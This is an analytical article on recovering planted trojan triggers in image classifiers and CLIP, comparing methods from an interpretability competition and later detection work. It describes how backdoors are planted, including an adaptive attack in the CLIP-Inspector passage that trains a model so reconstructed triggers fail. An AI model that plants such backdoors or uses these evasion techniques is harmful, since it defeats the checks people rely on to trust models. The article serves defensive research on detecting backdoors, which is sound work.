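Almost the whole gain comes from four triggers: the emoji, the clownfish, the sandwich and the donut. Their captions were right or nearly right, and the diffusion model could turn a vague pattern into a clear picture. The strawberry's caption, "fruit", was correct but didn't specify which fruit to draw, and people recognised the strawberry much less often than in the plain patches of 2023. A wrong caption is a greater risk, because redrawing can produce a clear picture of the wrong thing. The comparison can't isolate the effect of redrawing, since FEUD's first stage also has penalties that the older method lacked.

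Reese and colleagues explain that the team developed FEUD mainly for patches and that it struggled with other types of trigger. It did struggle with styles, averaging 12.5%, the level of chance. But it averaged 63% for objects, slightly higher than its 59% for patches, even though it scored only 3% for the apple. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Shriver calls the work "still very experimental".

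### RFLA-Gen2 sets the record

RFLA-Gen2 came first in the survey and was the only entry to beat the old record of 49%. FEUD came second with 45%, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth.

RFLA-Gen2 is the work of Yun and colleagues, a team from South Korea. Like RFLA-Gen, it fine-tunes BigGAN to produce disguised patches. Its main addition is a comparison with a clean network. After training on forks labelled "cicada", a network may also start to confuse "cicada" with classes that look like forks. The competition report gives no formula for this comparison, but a simple version for each class $j$ would be

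$$d_j = \operatorname{average}_{x \in j}\big[P^{\text{trojaned}}_{\text{target}}(x) - P^{\text{clean}}_{\text{target}}(x)\big]$$

where $x$ ranges over photographs of class $j$. A high $d_j$ for "spatula" would suggest that the trigger looks something like a spatula. For object triggers, the team checked whether the network assigned a generated patch to one of these newly confused classes. They also chose the most effective patches from several training runs.

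It's unclear which of these changes produced the record. UNIST, the team's university, credits careful tuning of the hyperparameters (settings such as the step size). Choosing among several runs could matter a lot by itself, because the original RFLA-Gen's scores varied widely.

### Who has a clean network to compare with?

Both entries that named all four secret triggers could use a clean reference network. RFLA-Gen2 relied on one throughout, and TextCAVs needed one to find triggers automatically. A clean network was easy to get in the competition because Casper and colleagues had made the trojaned network by fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50. An investigator is in the same position if a supplier has adapted a public model and says which one. If the supplier trained the network from scratch, the investigator would have to train a substitute for the clean reference. Even two clean networks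 differ if they are trained with different random seeds, so some of the top-ranked differences would have nothing to do with tampering.

A clean reference also changes what the search can find. If two networks both learn from ordinary photographs that cows stand on grass, their sensitivity to "grass" for the class "cow" will be about equal, and subtracting one from the other removes the association from the ranking. Like Ex-Ray's filter, this helps to detect an attack but hides accidental flaws. The clean X-ray classifier already had 13 sentences about support devices among its top 50, so subtracting its scores would hide whatever part of that association the two classifiers share.

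The secret object triggers may not have required feature synthesis. ImageNet has no "spoon" class, but its "wooden spoon" class has 50 photographs in the validation set. If the trigger works on these at its average rate of 24%, the network labels about 12 of them "lawn mower", which anyone who tabulated its errors would notice. By the same arithmetic, it would label about 20 of the 50 flowerpots "punching bag". RFLA-Gen2's guesses of "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" match ImageNet's class names, which fits the idea that confusions between classes helped to produce them. Three entries also found the carrot, which is more impressive because ImageNet has no class for carrots or anything very similar.

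### Crowdworkers' choices and experts' guesses

The two challenges rank the methods differently. Prototype Generation came last in the survey, with an average of at most 45%, but its developers named three of the four secret triggers. TextCAVs came third and was used to name all four. SNAFUE did well on object triggers in the 2023 survey, but Nguyen, who entered the competition with it, named only the spoon.

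Differences between the people guessing the triggers explain part of this. A contractor saw only ten images or a few words, while Tagade and Rumbelow knew that the class's own features would probably fill most of a prototype and could look for whatever didn't belong. They could also generate more images or paste a chair into a photograph to see what happened. Nguyen had the same freedom but used a method that others had developed. The difference in results could just as easily come from the triggers, since there were only four and one lucky guess raises an entry's score from three to four.

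The organisers accepted answers generously. "Flowerpot" counted as a potted plant, and Moore and Shriver's page records their guess as "Plant". "Christmas tree" did not count, although it is also a plant and often stands in a pot. An investigator who guessed it would have been close, and might have found the right answer by testing a few related objects.

### Are styles really harder?

Casper and colleagues conclude that patch and object triggers are discoverable, while style triggers "remain elusive". Patch and object triggers are discoverable in the sense that at least one method has recovered each of them. In 2023, most people recognised each known patch and object from the best method's images, and at least three entries named each secret object. But no single method has succeeded on all of them in any published set of scores. FEUD, the runner-up, failed on the apple and nearly failed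 on the strawberry. Someone who knows the target class and tries several methods will therefore probably get the answer from one of them.

The scores show only that no method has recovered the style triggers so far. None of the secret triggers was a style, so nobody has had a reason to run an open-ended search for an unknown one. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* said that methods suited to styles would be especially useful, but FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 both search for patches. TextCAVs should in principle suit styles better, because it can test the words "wood grain" as easily as "fork".

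The competition report offers two explanations. Current techniques may be unable to interpret style triggers, or these particular triggers may be too hard for crowdworkers to recognise. FEUD's captions partly support the first. The jaguar style makes the network output "vizsla", a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption describes a dog. Elephant skin makes it output "ice cream", and the caption describes food. In both cases the search seems to have drifted towards the target class despite its penalty, so there was probably no trace of the style to recognise.

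A survey using the real triggers would distinguish between the explanations. For the jellybean trigger, researchers could repaint ten new photographs of unrelated things in the jellybean style, using the algorithm that was used to poison the training data, and confirm that the network outputs "ruler" where the trigger should work. They could then show the images to 100 people with the original eight options. These images contain the trigger by construction, so the results would set a rough upper limit on how well a reconstruction could do. If 90% of people chose jellybeans, the trigger would be recognisable and the problem would lie with the techniques. If only about 12% did, even a perfect reconstruction would fail the survey.

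In the first case, the obvious next step would be to search over styles. The optimiser would adjust the numbers that control which textures a style-transfer network applies, instead of adjusting a patch. It would repaint a whole batch of photographs at every step. People could then take the same test with the resulting style. If the style reliably fooled the network but nobody could name it, that would support the suspicion that the network detects subtle traces of style transfer.

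### Planted features since 2024

RFLA-Gen2 set the record on this benchmark in March 2024, and no later method appears to have beaten it. Newer tests have changed the task, usually by replacing human judges or looking for triggers designed to be invisible.

The largest set contains 130 models, on which Li and colleagues tested SAIA in 2025. The planted dependencies fall into 18 categories, and researchers can control the type of attribute and how strongly the model depends on it. The 2023 benchmark lacks that control. It has one network and one strength per trigger, so researchers can't use it to measure how weak an association has to be before a method misses it.

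*DISTIL* (2025) also reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model. It starts from pure noise and uses the classifier's gradients to steer the diffusion model towards a pattern that acts like a trigger, adding extra random noise at every step. It needs no clean images, and unlike FEUD's, its diffusion model shapes the pattern from the beginning.

Work on transformers has concentrated on the network's internals. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies how these models represent different backdoor attacks internally and introduces a simple check of the weights for signs of a backdoor. This check can flag a possible backdoor but doesn't produce an image to inspect. The paper also proposes tracing the circuits that carry out a backdoor, but only when the trigger is already known.

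*CLIP-Inspector* tests its method against an attacker who knows how it works and, as with GRASP, makes the trojan sensitive to small changes in the trigger. The attacker learns a trigger in the usual way, freezes it, and then trains the model on three kinds of image: clean ones with correct labels, ones with the exact trigger and the target label, and ones with a slightly altered trigger and correct labels. This attack reduced the success rate of the reconstructed triggers by about 20% on average. Casper and colleagues did the opposite by varying their patches during planting, so their patches are probably easier to recover than a determined attacker's triggers.

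*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a suspected trigger that the researchers did not plant. They found suspicious images with a caption about a birthday cake whose candles form a number. To recover the trigger, they optimised a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, so that pasting the pattern into photographs from CC3M, a web collection of captioned images, would move CLIP's embeddings towards that caption. The result had a high success rate. The researchers acknowledge that the search may have produced an ordinary adversarial pattern, but argue that this procedure is not effective at creating strong ones. That makes a real backdoor more likely. But there is no known answer to check against, as there was in the competition, so the case would be stronger if a photograph of the suspected object had the same effect as the optimised pattern.
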